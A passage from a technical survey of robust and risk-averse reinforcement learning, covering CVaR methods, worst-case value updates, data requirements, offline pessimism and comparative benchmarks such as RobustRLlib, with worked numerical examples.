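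EPOpt follows the sampling approach of *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (2014), which estimates the gradient of CVaR from the worst episodes. At level 0.05, this discards 95 percent of the data, including useful information from episodes that went well because of a good action. If the worst episodes all have the same return, the standard gradient is zero and learning stops.

One remedy is to run more episodes under difficult conditions, as *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) does. The designer must be able to control those conditions, as in a simulator. *An Active Learning Framework for Efficient Robust Policy Search* (2019) describes a method that learns which simulators are hard for the current policy. In its example, the method uses 24 exploratory episodes and 24 in hard simulators, 80 percent fewer in total than EPOpt's 240. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization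 for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) instead mixes a policy trained on average return with an adjustable one. This helps mainly if cautious and ordinary behaviour match in most states.

In *Return Capping*, Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) keep every episode but count any return above a cap as equal to the cap. They prove that maximizing the average capped return also maximizes CVaR if the cap equals the VaR of the policy with the highest CVaR. That value is unknown in advance, so the algorithm estimates it during training, subject to a minimum set by the designer.

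In a maze where the short route passes a guard who sometimes imposes a large penalty, all six runs with return capping learned the safe detour. Of six runs that trained PPO on the worst episodes, two learned the detour, one learned the short route and three never reached the goal. However, setting the minimum cap to the theoretically correct value made return capping perform worse in this maze. With that value, the policy settled on the short route before it discovered the detour, a problem that the equivalence theorem does not address.

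*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) uses the fact that CVaR is the average of the VaRs at all levels up to $\alpha$. It adds a VaR term, which a Bellman-style update can learn from every episode, without changing the overall objective. In the paper's tests, this substantially improved on the standard CVaR gradient.

*Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) improves the accumulated-reward approach. The original version gives the agent feedback only at the end of the episode, and its update can converge to zero everywhere from an unsuitable initial guess. Muni and colleagues instead reward each reduction in the shortfall as it happens. Without discounting, this is the same step-by-step reward that return capping uses. They prove that the new update converges from any bounded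 initial guess, and one run gives policies for all risk levels.

*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) also tracks accumulated reward, which in its setting comes from partly corrupted human feedback. In all such methods, the accumulated reward sufficiently summarizes the past only if the agent observes the full state. A robot trained on randomized simulators doesn't observe the friction, so its earlier slips also matter when deciding how cautious to be.

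## Worst-case value updates learned from data

Most of the methods covered so far get their robustness from an opponent, a randomized simulator or a selection of episodes. Another group puts the robust Bellman update directly into a learning algorithm. The inner minimum is still the obstacle, because all the data come from the nominal environment. For several uncertainty sets, a formula makes it possible to compute the minimum from nominal data, much as the closed-form norm penalties do. Researchers have worked out in detail how much data these methods need, including one setting in which no amount is enough.

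### A small chance of the worst state

Wang and Zou (2022), in *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use the *contamination model*. At each step, the nominal dynamics apply with probability $1-R$, and an adversary picks the next state with probability $R$. The adversary always picks the state with the lowest value, so the robust update needs no search over distributions:

$$v(s) \leftarrow \max_a \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma(1-R)\sum_{s'} P_0(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s') + \gamma R \min_{s'} v(s') \Big]$$

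(The paper uses costs instead of rewards, so its worst case is a maximum.) If the worst state has value zero, as in the earlier example of the fallen robot, the last term disappears, leaving an ordinary update with discount factor $\gamma(1-R)$. At $R = 0.1$, a discount factor of 0.99 becomes 0.891.

This greatly shortens the agent's planning horizon. Suppose it can have a reward of 1 now or a reward of 2 after 20 steps. The later reward is worth 1.64 at a discount factor of 0.99 but only 0.20 at 0.891, because the chance of 20 steps without interference is 12 percent. The robust agent therefore takes the immediate reward.

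If the worst state has some other value, the last term adds the same amount to every action in every state, so the ranking of actions doesn't change. A designer who uses the same $R$ everywhere therefore gets the ordinary optimal policy for a shorter horizon. The robot still crosses the polished floor at any uniform $R$ below 1, because the adversary reduces the value of both routes by the same fraction. It switches to the carpet only if $R$ is larger on the floor, for example if $R$ is above 0.111 on the floor and zero on the carpet.

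The equivalence also means that some ordinary training is already robust in this sense. A designer who cares about returns at a discount factor of 0.999 but trains at 0.99 gets the policy that is optimal under a contamination of about 0.009 per step.

### The robust policy gradient

Wang and Zou also derive a policy gradient for the contamination model. Write $u^\pi(s)$ for the ordinary return of policy $\pi$ from state $s$ at the lower discount factor $\gamma(1-R)$. Solving the update for a fixed policy gives its robust value:

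$$v^\pi(s) = u^\pi(s) + \frac{\gamma R}{1-\gamma}\,\min_{s'} u^\pi(s')$$

The gradient has a part for each term. One raises the return from the starting state, and the other raises the return from the worst state, where the adversary sends the agent. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $R = 0.1$, the second part has a weight of 9.9. The gradient doesn't exist at policies where a small change can switch which state is worst, so the algorithm uses a *subgradient*, a substitute that is still defined there.

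Wang and Zou prove that this method converges to the best robust policy if the policy is a table with a separate probability for each state and action, the gradients are exact, and every state has a nonzero chance of being the starting state. To get a convergence rate, they replace the minimum with a smooth approximation. The number of steps to reach error $\epsilon$ then grows as $\epsilon^{-3}$, compared with $\epsilon^{-2}$ for the ordinary policy gradient. If the algorithm must also learn the values from samples, the number it needs grows as $\epsilon^{-7}$, so halving the error takes 128 times as much data.

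For a tabular policy, the extra work is avoidable because one policy maximizes $u^\pi$ from every state at once, so ordinary training at the lower discount factor finds the same optimum. The robust gradient is useful for policy classes in which no single policy is best from every state, such as small neural networks, but the convergence theorem doesn't cover those classes.

In Wang and Zou's experiments, the method achieved a higher worst-case value than ordinary policy gradients on small random problems and a simulated taxi task. On the taxi task, it also beat RARL with an adversary that picks the next state with probability $R$. The experiments scored policies on the same objective that the method optimizes, so the results show that the optimization works but not that the policy withstands other changes.

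### One number instead of a distribution

The contamination adversary acts with a fixed probability. A total variation set is slightly larger and lets the adversary move up to $\rho$ of probability from any outcomes to any others, as in the original robot example. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, use a *dual form* that replaces the search over distributions with a search over one number. An equivalent way to write it is

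$$\min_{p} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,v(s') = \max_{\eta} \Big\{ \eta - \mathbb{E}_{P_0}\big[(\eta - v(s'))^+\big] - \rho\,\big(\eta - \min_{s'} v(s')\big)^+ \Big\}.$$

The expectation is over the nominal dynamics, so an algorithm can estimate it from nominal data. For crossing the floor, the best choice is $\eta = 10$. The average shortfall below 10 is 1 and the last term is $0.2 \times 10 = 2$. Subtracting both from 10 leaves 7, and discounting by 0.9 gives 6.3, the worst case calculated earlier.

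A chi-squared set limits the average squared relative change in the probabilities, $\sum_{s'} P_0(s')\,(1 - p(s')/P_0(s'))^2$, to at most $\rho$. Its dual form is

$$\max_{\eta} \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_{P_0}\big[\min(v,\eta)\big] - \sqrt{\rho\,\mathrm{Var}_{P_0}\big(\min(v,\eta)\big)} \Big\}.$$

This caps the next state's value at $\eta$, then subtracts a multiple of the capped value's standard deviation. KL sets have a similar formula, given earlier.

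The sets differ in more than their formulas. The table applies each one to both routes, with radii chosen so that the last three give the same value for crossing.

| Set | Radius | Cross the floor | Take the carpet | Robust choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | 0.2 | 6.48 | 5.76 | Cross |
| Total variation | 0.2 | 6.30 | 5.76 | Cross |
| Chi-squared | 0.444 | 6.30 | 7.20 | Carpet |
| KL | 0.154 | 6.30 | 7.20 | Carpet |

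The robot never falls on the carpet under the nominal dynamics. Chi-squared and KL adversaries can't make it fall there, because they can only change the probabilities of outcomes that are already possible. Total variation and contamination adversaries can, because they can add new outcomes. A designer who suspects that the simulator leaves out a kind of failure therefore needs total variation or contamination, but can use chi-squared or KL if only the probabilities are in doubt.

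### Robust fitted Q-iteration

Fitted Q-iteration learns from a fixed set of recorded transitions by repeatedly training a function $Q(s,a)$ to predict the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data* (Panaganti, Xu and colleagues, 2022) presents a robust version, RFQI, for total variation sets.

Two parts of the dual form are impractical in a large problem. One is the minimum over all states. Panaganti and colleagues assume that there is a *fail-state*, which gives no reward and which the agent can never leave. With nonnegative rewards, the minimum is then zero. The other is the search for $\eta$, which the algorithm would have to repeat for every state and action. RFQI instead trains a single function $g(s,a)$ to give the right $\eta$ everywhere, by minimizing the average over the data of

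$$\big(g(s,a) - v(s')\big)^+ - (1-\rho)\,g(s,a), \qquad v(s') = \max_b Q(s',b).$$

This is the loss that statisticians use to estimate quantiles. Its minimizer is the level that the next state's value stays at or below with probability $1-\rho$. The algorithm then trains $Q$ toward the target

$$r + \gamma\Big[(1-\rho)\,g(s,a) - \big(g(s,a) - v(s')\big)^+\Big]$$

and repeats both steps. In the robot example, $g = 10$ for crossing. A recorded success has a target of 7.2 and a recorded fall has a target of −1.8. Nine successes for every fall give an average of 6.3, so ordinary regression recovers the worst case.

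The method works with one recorded next state per action because its formula is a plain average once $g$ is known. The chi-squared and KL formulas above are harder to use this way, since a single outcome has no variance and the KL average over one outcome equals that outcome's value. Panaganti and colleagues left the chi-squared and KL sets to future work.

If the simulator is deterministic, $g(s,a)$ is the value of the only possible next state, and the target becomes $r + \gamma(1-\rho)v(s')$. Exact RFQI would then be the same as lowering the discount factor. Panaganti and colleagues report gains over non-robust methods on Cartpole and Hopper, whose standard versions are deterministic. Either the lower discount factor helped on these tasks, or the networks did not fully distinguish nearby states and so behaved as if the outcomes were random.

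Their theorem bounds the robust return that RFQI loses after $K$ rounds on $N$ transitions. Apart from errors that depend on the function classes, the bound is

$$\frac{\gamma^K}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{16}{\rho(1-\gamma)^3}\sqrt{\frac{18\,C \log(2|\mathcal{F}||\mathcal{G}|/\delta)}{N}}.$$

$|\mathcal{F}|$ and $|\mathcal{G}|$ are the numbers of candidate functions for $Q$ and $g$, and $\delta$ controls the probability that the bound fails. The constant $C$ measures *coverage* and is large if some policy would often visit a state-action pair that is rare in the data. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\rho = 0.1$, perfect coverage ($C = 1$) and a logarithm of only 10, the second term falls to a tenth of the maximum return only after about $5 \times 10^{16}$ transitions. The bound also grows without limit as $\rho$ approaches zero, although the problem then becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. The bound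 shows that the method is sound but gives no useful estimate of how much data to collect.

### How much data robustness needs

Shi and colleagues obtained much sharper results for problems with finitely many states and actions. They assume a *generative model*, a simulator that can draw a next state for any state and action. The algorithm estimates the nominal dynamics from these draws and then runs robust value iteration on the estimate. For $S$ states and $A$ actions, the table shows how many draws the algorithm needs, ignoring constants and logarithms, to find a policy whose worst-case return is within $\epsilon$ of the best. The last column assumes 100 states, 10 actions, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 1$.

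| Problem | Draws needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $\dfrac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2}$ | $10^9$ |
| Total variation, $\rho = 0.2$ | $\dfrac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^2\max\{1-\gamma,\rho\}\,\epsilon^2}$ | $5 \times 10^7$ |
| Chi-squared, $\rho = 1$ | $\dfrac{SA(1+\rho)}{(1-\gamma)^4\epsilon^2}$ | $2 \times 10^{11}$ |

Robust learning with total variation sets thus never needs more data than ordinary learning, and here it needs a twentieth as much. A matching lower bound shows that no method can do much better. For chi-squared sets, the formula matches the lower bound when $\rho$ is around 1, where robust learning takes about $1/(1-\gamma)$ times as much data as ordinary learning. At other radii, a gap remains between the formula and the lower bound.

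Total variation is easier because it brings the states' values closer together. At every step, the adversary can send the agent from any state to the worst one with probability $\rho$, so the advantage of a good starting state soon disappears. The values of two states can therefore differ by at most about $1/\rho$, which is 5 in the example, compared with up to 100 in the ordinary problem. With smaller differences, the samples vary less, and fewer are needed for the same accuracy.

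But the advantage depends on measuring the error in absolute terms. An error of 1 is small when values differ by up to 100 and large when they differ by at most 5. If the designer wants the error to be a fixed fraction of the range of values, the formulas imply that the total variation problem takes 20 times *more* data than the ordinary one.

The square root in the chi-squared formula explains the opposite result. Suppose the robot falls with probability 0.0001. At a radius of 1, the adversary can raise this to about 0.0101, roughly a hundredfold increase. If the probability is zero, the adversary can't raise it, so the learner has to distinguish 0.0001 from zero, which takes on the order of 10,000 draws. Under total variation, mistaking 0.0001 for zero changes the worst-case probability of a fall by only 0.0001.

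Shi and colleagues extend the results to fixed datasets by replacing $SA$ with one divided by the frequency of the rarest state-action pair in the data. The requirement in the example rises by a factor of 1,000 if that pair makes up a millionth of the data, and there is no guarantee if the pair is missing.

### States that training never visits

A generative model can start the robot in any state, including on the floor after a fall, but an *online* learner only runs episodes in the nominal environment from the usual starting state. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (Lu, Zhong et al., 2024) proves that such a learner can fail however long it trains.

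Their example has a good state with a reward of 1 per step and a bad state with no reward. An episode lasts three steps and starts in the good state, which the agent never leaves under the nominal dynamics. In the bad state, one action returns to the good state with probability $p$ and the other with a lower probability $q$, but the learner doesn't know which is which. A total variation adversary sends the agent to the bad state with probability $\rho$, so the action chosen there affects the worst-case return. Since training never reaches the bad state, the learner can only guess. With $\rho = 0.1$, $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.5$, guessing lowers the worst-case return by an average of 0.02 per episode, and training on more episodes doesn't reduce this loss.

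Lu and colleagues state the result in terms of *robust regret*, the gap between the best possible worst-case return and the worst-case return of the learner's policies, summed over $K$ episodes. For episodes of $H$ steps, some problems force a regret of order $\rho H K$. Making the bad state barely reachable doesn't help much, because if the agent gets there with probability $2^{-H}$ and $H = 50$, a single visit takes about $10^{15}$ episodes on average. An earlier paper had claimed that learning is possible whenever the nominal dynamics can reach every state, but Lu and colleagues found an error in its proof.

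The difficulty depends on how the data are collected. Many simulators can start an episode from any position, so a designer can supply the missing experience by starting some episodes with the robot lying on the floor. On a real robot, or in a simulator that allows only the standard start, the designer needs another assumption.

Lu and colleagues assume that the lowest optimal worst-case value of any state is zero. A fail-state guarantees this. The adversary then does the most damage by sending the agent somewhere it can no longer earn anything, so the agent doesn't need to know what to do there. More precisely, the total variation worst case becomes

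$$(1-\rho)\,\min_{p}\Big\{\sum_{s'} p(s')\,v(s') \;:\; p(s') \le \frac{P_0(s' \mid s,a)}{1-\rho}\Big\}.$$

The minimum is the CVaR from the previous section, applied to the next state's value at level $1-\rho$. It only reweights outcomes that training can produce. Over $t$ steps, the adversary can make a run at most $(1-\rho)^{-t}$ times as likely, but the factor in front multiplies the later rewards by $(1-\rho)^t$. The two factors cancel, so a state that training almost never visits contributes almost nothing to the worst-case return.

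Under this assumption, the algorithm of Lu and colleagues plans with optimistic estimates of the robust values, which draws it toward states it has seldom visited. It needs about $\min\{H, 1/\rho\}\,H^2SA/\epsilon^2$ samples, which again is never more than ordinary learning needs. The July 2026 version of the paper applies the method to inventory control, where an emergency state with no further reward serves as the fail-state. The assumption doesn't suit a robot that can get up after a fall, because the fallen state has positive value. Adding an artificial fail-state to the model doesn't solve this, since a total variation adversary could then send the robot to it.

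*Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does not require a fail-state and covers total variation, KL and chi-squared sets. Its guarantee depends on the *supremal visitation ratio*, which measures how much more often the agent can visit a state under the shifted dynamics than in training. If the agent reaches a state once in a million episodes in training and once in ten under the worst-case dynamics, the ratio is 100,000. He, Liu and colleagues prove that every online algorithm needs more data as this ratio grows, and that learning can take exponentially long if the ratio has no limit. In their simulations, the learned policies also got worse as the ratio increased.

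Other recent work extends online learning. *ORVIT* (2025) also covers a general family of divergences and doesn't need a policy that already explores well. Gu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Regularized Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes with Linear Function Approximation*, replace the table with linear functions and prove that a policy-optimization method can match the guarantees of value-based ones. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) studies the same regret for broader classes of functions. It presents the regret as a way to address the need to control the risk of worst-case outcomes during learning. But all training takes place in the nominal environment, so a low robust regret doesn't mean that the robot fell less often while it learned.

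### Pessimism about the data

Offline reinforcement learning has a robustness problem even if the environment never changes. An ordinary algorithm can overestimate an action that is rare in the recorded data, choose it for that reason, and never correct the error because it collects no new data. Many offline methods are therefore *pessimistic* and assume the worst wherever the data are inconclusive. One version maximizes the return under the least favourable model that fits the data. This amounts to solving a robust MDP whose uncertainty set comes from the data.

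RAMBO, which Marc Rigter and coauthors published in 2022, turns this idea into adversarial training. It learns a neural network model of the dynamics and uses that model as the adversary. Training alternates between improving the policy inside the model and changing the model to lower the policy's return while still fitting the recorded transitions. As with RARL, the guarantee applies to the solution of the game, not to the alternating updates used to search for it.

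Pessimism of this kind protects against uncertainty about the nominal environment, but not against a real environment that differs from the one in the recordings. RFQI guards against that difference, but it centres its uncertainty set on the recorded frequencies and makes no allowance for small samples. Jose Blanchet and coauthors combined both protections in 2023 under the name *double pessimism*. Their method considers every nominal model that fits the data and takes the worst case over an uncertainty set around each one.

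The earlier record has ten falls in 100 crossings, and we treat the carpet's value of 7.2 as certain here. The 95 percent set includes fall probabilities up to about 0.164, at which crossing is worth 7.53. Allowing only for a shift of 0.05 makes crossing worth 7.65, as before. Both values exceed 7.2, so the robot crosses in either case. Allowing for both limited data and the shift raises the fall probability to 0.214 and lowers the value of crossing to 7.08, so the robot takes the carpet. With 10,000 crossings in the log, the allowance for limited data would almost disappear, but the shift of 0.05 would stay the same.

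Double pessimism also weakens the coverage requirement. The data need to cover only what the best robust policy would do under the dynamics in the set. Lu and colleagues report that the method needs on the order of $C H^4 S^2 A/\epsilon^2$ samples for total variation sets, where $C$ measures this partial coverage. The data must still include the states where the adversary would send that policy, so a log of a robot walking perfectly without ever stumbling doesn't meet the requirement.

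### Neural networks and the choice of radius

Coverage is hard to check in a large problem. The constant $C$ in RFQI's bound compares the data with the states that every possible policy would visit, and a designer with only a log of transitions cannot calculate it. For a walking robot, most motor commands in most positions never appear in any log, so $C$ is probably enormous or infinite.

The theorem for RFQI also requires *completeness*, meaning that the robust update of any function in the class $\mathcal{F}$ must be close to some function in the class. A bigger network doesn't guarantee this, because the class must then also approximate the updates of the functions it adds. The class $\mathcal{G}$ must also contain a good $g$ for every candidate $Q$. Finally, the theorem assumes that each round finds the best fit to the data, which gradient descent on a neural network may not find.

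None of these theorems gives a way to choose the radius. The designer can use data from the nominal environment to check how accurately they have estimated it, but not to learn how far the real environment will differ from it. The radius applies to every step, so its effect over time depends on how long a step is. With a fail-state and $\rho = 0.01$, the adversary can end the episode with probability 0.01 at each step, so the policy effectively plans about 100 steps ahead. That is one second for a robot with 100 control steps per second, but only half a second if the designer doubles the control rate and keeps the same radius. To keep the same protection over time, the designer would have to roughly halve the radius.

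## What comparative tests show about the methods

Most of the experiments described so far compared one new method with a few rivals, on tasks and disturbances that the new method's inventors chose. Benchmarks test several methods under the same conditions. The largest is RobustRLlib, which Chen and colleagues released in October 2026 with 17 robust methods and six standard ones. The robust methods do better on average, but not in the pattern that worst-case theory suggests. The scores are averages over chosen disturbances, so they are limited evidence about a worst-case guarantee.

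### How RobustRLlib scores a policy

The main comparison covers 14 robust methods and the six standard ones. Six of the robust methods learn online and eight learn offline from a fixed dataset. Chen and colleagues train each method with five random seeds, freeze the resulting policies, and run each one for 20 episodes under each of 220 disturbances. They use another 44 disturbances to separate the different kinds of shift and nine to test combined shifts, for a total of 273.

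The tasks include walking robots, robot arms, mazes and vehicles. Most disturbances multiply one physical quantity, such as gravity or motor strength, by a fixed factor. For Hopper, the factor is 0.9 or 1.1 at the mildest of four levels and 0.6 or 1.4 at the strongest.

Returns differ widely between tasks, so the benchmark rescales them:

$$S = 100\,\frac{\bar R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

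Here $\bar R$ is the policy's average return, and $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are fixed reference values for the task. For Hopper, $R_{\min}$ is −20, the return of a random policy, and $R_{\max}$ is 3,234, the return of an expert policy, so an average return of 1,607 scores 50. The final score averages over the disturbances of each quantity, then over quantities, then over tasks.

### The lead over standard methods

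The robust methods lead the standard ones by 10.3 points under the mildest shifts and by 5.1 under the strongest, and both groups get worse as the shifts grow. Worst-case theory suggests that the lead should grow instead, because a policy that gives up some ordinary performance for protection should gain most when conditions are bad. The lead may shrink partly because both groups' scores fall, since halving both scores also halves the difference between them. But a lead of ten points when gravity changes by a tenth suggests that many of these methods just produce better policies for the ordinary task.

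The lead also depends on which methods are in each group. Only two of the six standard methods learn online, and the online and offline methods face partly different tasks. It is fairer to compare each method with the standard algorithm it builds on. The table groups the methods by what they change during training. IQL (implicit Q-learning) is a standard offline algorithm.

| Methods | Gain over own base algorithm | 95% interval | Gain over the average standard method |
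|---|---|---|---|
| Online, altered observations or stored data | 5.5 | 2.8 to 8.3 | 9.5 |
| Online, altered physics (domain randomization and RARL) | 6.6 | 3.8 to 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Offline, altered training objective | 3.8 | 0.8 to 6.4 | 2.9 |
| Offline, altered data | −0.1 | −2.7 to 2.1 | 7.6 |
| Offline, futures generated by a learned model | 2.5 | −0.3 to 4.9 | 9.8 |

The methods that generate futures beat the average standard method by 9.8 points, but they all build on IQL, which accounts for 7.3 of those points. The figure for altered physics is an average of the results for RARL and domain randomization, so it doesn't show how much RARL contributes.

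Offline methods gain little over their base algorithms. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because a fixed dataset contains few examples of the disturbed conditions, and because offline methods are already cautious about actions the data don't cover.

The comparison with base algorithms leaves out three offline methods that have no matching base, including RFQI, from the previous section, and RORL, which smooths the policy and its value estimates around the recorded states. The averages in the table imply that these two together scored about 8.5 points below plain IQL. Since Chen and colleagues call RORL their strongest offline method, most of the shortfall probably comes from RFQI.

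RFQI's radius may be the explanation. When the dynamics are deterministic, exact RFQI only lowers the discount factor. The benchmark uses a radius of 0.5 on Hopper, which would turn a discount factor of 0.99 into 0.495. The policy would then plan about two control steps ahead, or 16 milliseconds, which is far too short for a hop. The networks may not learn the exact solution, but a radius this large makes little sense for a task with so many steps per second.

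### Which shifts each method withstands

Chen and colleagues tested the kinds of shift separately by applying 22 disturbances to Hopper, including sensor noise, distorted motor commands, changed physics and delays. Soft actor-critic with domain randomization did best under changed dynamics and delayed execution. ATLA-SA, a method designed for false observations, did best under disturbed observations and disturbed actions. The best offline method depended on the kind of shift.

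Chen and colleagues conclude that the shift a method targets does not reliably predict where it works best. The two leading online methods are only partial evidence for this, because each outperformed the other methods on the shift it targets and, surprisingly, on another as well. ATLA-SA plausibly did so because an agent that sees a false observation takes a wrong action, so training against false observations also gives it practice in recovering from wrong actions.

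The success of domain randomization is harder to explain with the theorems. On the walking and hopping robots, the training simulators vary gravity, body shape and motor strength by at most 10 percent, while the main tests vary them by up to 40 percent. The transfer bounds assume that the real environment is one of the training simulators, which is true only at the mildest test level. The policy has no memory, so it probably learned a way of moving that tolerates more variation than it was trained on.

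RARL's guarantee also covers few of these tests. During training, its adversary can push Hopper's foot with at most 5 newtons, but one test applies a force of 60 newtons to the torso.

### ATLA-SA and the bound behind its penalty

ATLA-SA combines an adversary, a policy with memory and a smoothness penalty. The penalty comes from *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020). In that paper's model, the adversary shows the agent a false state $\hat s$ from a set $B(s)$ of states near the true state $s$, but doesn't change the true state or the dynamics.

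Let $V^\pi$ be the policy's ordinary value and $\tilde V^\pi$ its value under the worst false observations. Their Theorem 5 bounds the loss:

$$\max_s \big[V^\pi(s) - \tilde V^\pi(s)\big] \;\le\; \alpha \max_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big)$$

$$\alpha = 2\Big[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big] \max |r|$$

The total variation distance $D_{TV}$ measures how much the action probabilities change when the agent sees $\hat s$ instead of $s$. A policy that reacts little to small changes in its observations therefore can't lose much reward. The method penalizes the squared change in the policy's average action at the worst nearby observation, scaled by the policy's randomness.

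The bound supports the idea but gives no useful guarantee. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, $\alpha$ is about 19,800, while no policy can lose more than 100, so the bound is informative only if the distance stays below about 0.005. For a policy that adds Gaussian noise to its actions, that limit allows the average action to shift by only about a hundredth of the noise's standard deviation. The bound also uses the largest change over all states, while the penalty adds up changes over the states visited in training.

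Smoothness can't fix a policy that is fragile for other reasons. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this in a small grid world, using an exactly optimal policy without a neural network. An adversary that shifts the observed position by one square makes the agent walk into a trap repeatedly. A controller with eight memory states almost eliminates the damage.

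For a fixed policy, finding the worst false observations is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The adversary's action is the false observation, and its reward is the negative of the agent's. Alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA) trains this adversary and the policy in turn, as RARL does. Neither method is guaranteed to converge. ATLA-SA adds the penalty and a recurrent network with a memory of up to 100 steps.

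Zhang and colleagues tested each policy with six types of attack, which together included hundreds of adversaries. They trained 21 agents per method and reported results for the one with median robustness. The table gives that agent's average return under the most damaging attack.

| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 636 | 1,086 | −872 | −660 |
| PPO with memory | 784 | 1,259 | −513 | −886 |
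| PPO with the penalty | 1,076 | 2,908 | 2,511 | 3,028 |
| ATLA with memory | 1,224 | 3,219 | 716 | 2,485 |
| ATLA-SA | 1,772 | 3,239 | 3,765 | 4,806 |

Memory alone helped little. The adversary and the penalty each helped, and the combination did best on all four robots, though on Walker2d the penalty added almost nothing. On HalfCheetah, the protection lowered the return from 7,117 to 6,157 when there was no attack.

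RobustRLlib tests ATLA-SA less severely. Its attack searches within a radius of at most 0.05 for the observation that changes the policy's action most, while ATLA-SA trains on Hopper with a radius of 0.075. This attack can be weak. Zhang and colleagues found in 2020 that it left an ordinary PPO policy on Walker2d with a return of 4,469, while another attack with the same radius left it with 914. RobustRLlib's attack is also designed for policies without memory, so it may miss weaknesses in ATLA-SA, which has memory.

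The comparison with PPO is not quite even either. Chen and colleagues followed the original settings, which give ATLA-SA about 5 million training steps and PPO 2 million. Some of ATLA-SA's lead may therefore come from longer training.

### Combined shifts and larger robots

Real robots face several problems at once. Chen and colleagues tested the strongest online and offline methods in their comparison, ATLA-SA and RORL, under combined shifts on Hopper and on a robot arm that pushes an object to a goal. Both methods fell below half their nominal scores and did worse than under any single shift.

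Changed dynamics lowered scores the most on both tasks. Delay alone reduced Hopper's score by about two-thirds, probably because a balancing robot falls if it reacts late. Moving the goal reduced the arm's score by a quarter. Some of the ranges were extreme, with the arm's link masses varying from 0.03 to 32 times their normal values, so low scores in those ranges don't mean the methods would fail under milder combinations.

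The benchmark also includes simulations of a Unitree G1 humanoid and a Franka arm that opens a drawer. For these two robots, Chen and colleagues measured safety as well as performance. They counted a humanoid episode as safe if the robot stayed upright for 20 seconds with its commands delayed by 20 to 80 milliseconds, and a drawer episode as safe if the total penalty for pushing joints toward their limits did not exceed a set threshold.

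On the humanoid, the two highest-performing policies survived only about a quarter of the delayed episodes. PPO with domain randomization opened the drawer in 99.6 percent of episodes but never stayed within the joint budget. SPiDR, which trains with a safety constraint and penalizes uncertainty about the next state, matched that success rate and stayed within the budget in 84 percent of episodes.

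The randomized policy was trained only to maximize return, which didn't penalize strain on the joints, so the drawer result doesn't show that randomization failed at its objective. A worst-case guarantee on return wouldn't have helped either, because it doesn't limit harms that the designer leaves out of the reward.

Another test used π0.5, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned it to insert a battery into a computer mouse with two arms, and measured how closely its movements followed recorded demonstrations. It kept 95 percent of its normal performance under the strongest change in gravity, but only 33 percent under the strongest blur. Changing the brightness altered the images about seven times as much as the blur did, but had almost no effect on performance.

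This test provides little evidence about robust training methods, since it involved only one model. But it shows a problem with uncertainty sets like $B(s)$ when the observations are images. A set that limits how much the pixels change could include harmless changes in brightness and exclude a much more damaging blur.

### Results from two earlier benchmarks

The RRLS benchmark of Zouitine and colleagues comes closer to a worst-case test. It divides the range of each physical parameter into evenly spaced values, runs the policy on every combination, and reports both the lowest and the average score. The table shows averages over five robots and ten seeds, again scaled so that TD3 scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1. The last row is the noisy version of Tessler and colleagues' method.

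| Method | Worst physics tested | Average over the tested physics |
|---|---|---|
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Domain randomization | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| RARL | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| Noisy-action adversary | −0.58 | −0.58 |

The ranking of the methods depends on whether the tests measure worst-case or average performance. M2TD3, which trains against the worst parameters, scores highest under the worst physics, while domain randomization, which trains for the average, scores highest on average. These results are consistent with the methods' objectives, but scores vary so much between training runs that many of the differences are uncertain. Under the worst physics, RARL scored higher than domain randomization on two of the five robots and lower on the other three.

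RARL's average is lower than that of ordinary training. In 2017, however, Pinto and colleagues found that RARL raised the average return on most tasks, even without disturbances. They used an older base algorithm and changed the physics less, so RARL's benefit seems to depend heavily on the implementation and the test.

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) covers more kinds of disturbance, with over 60 tasks but only four robust methods. In two robot-arm tasks, features of the scene varied together, such as the distance to a door and the height of its handle. RSC is designed for this kind of shift. It rewrites stored experience so that the policy doesn't rely on accidental correlations, and it held up better than ATLA and another method.

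These disturbances were present during both training and testing, so the result shows how well the methods learn under a disturbance, not how well they withstand a new one. Gu and colleagues tested ordinary PPO with disturbances that were present in training and with new ones, and its performance fell fastest with noise that had been absent from training.

They also used a language model as an adversary. It received the task, the current state and the reward, then chose the false observation. On a simulated four-legged robot, this lowered PPO's performance more than random noise from the same range did. Testing with random noise therefore underestimates the damage an adversary of the same strength can do.

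### Randomized training for language models that use tools

The idea of domain randomization has also reached language models that call software tools. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, apply 22 types of disturbance to 199 tool-use problems and group them by the part of the decision process they affect:

- Observation disturbances include typing errors and rephrased requests.
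- Action disturbances add misleading duplicate tools.
- Reward disturbances put misleading information about cost or speed into the tools' names and descriptions.
- Transition disturbances make the first tool call return an error, such as a timeout.

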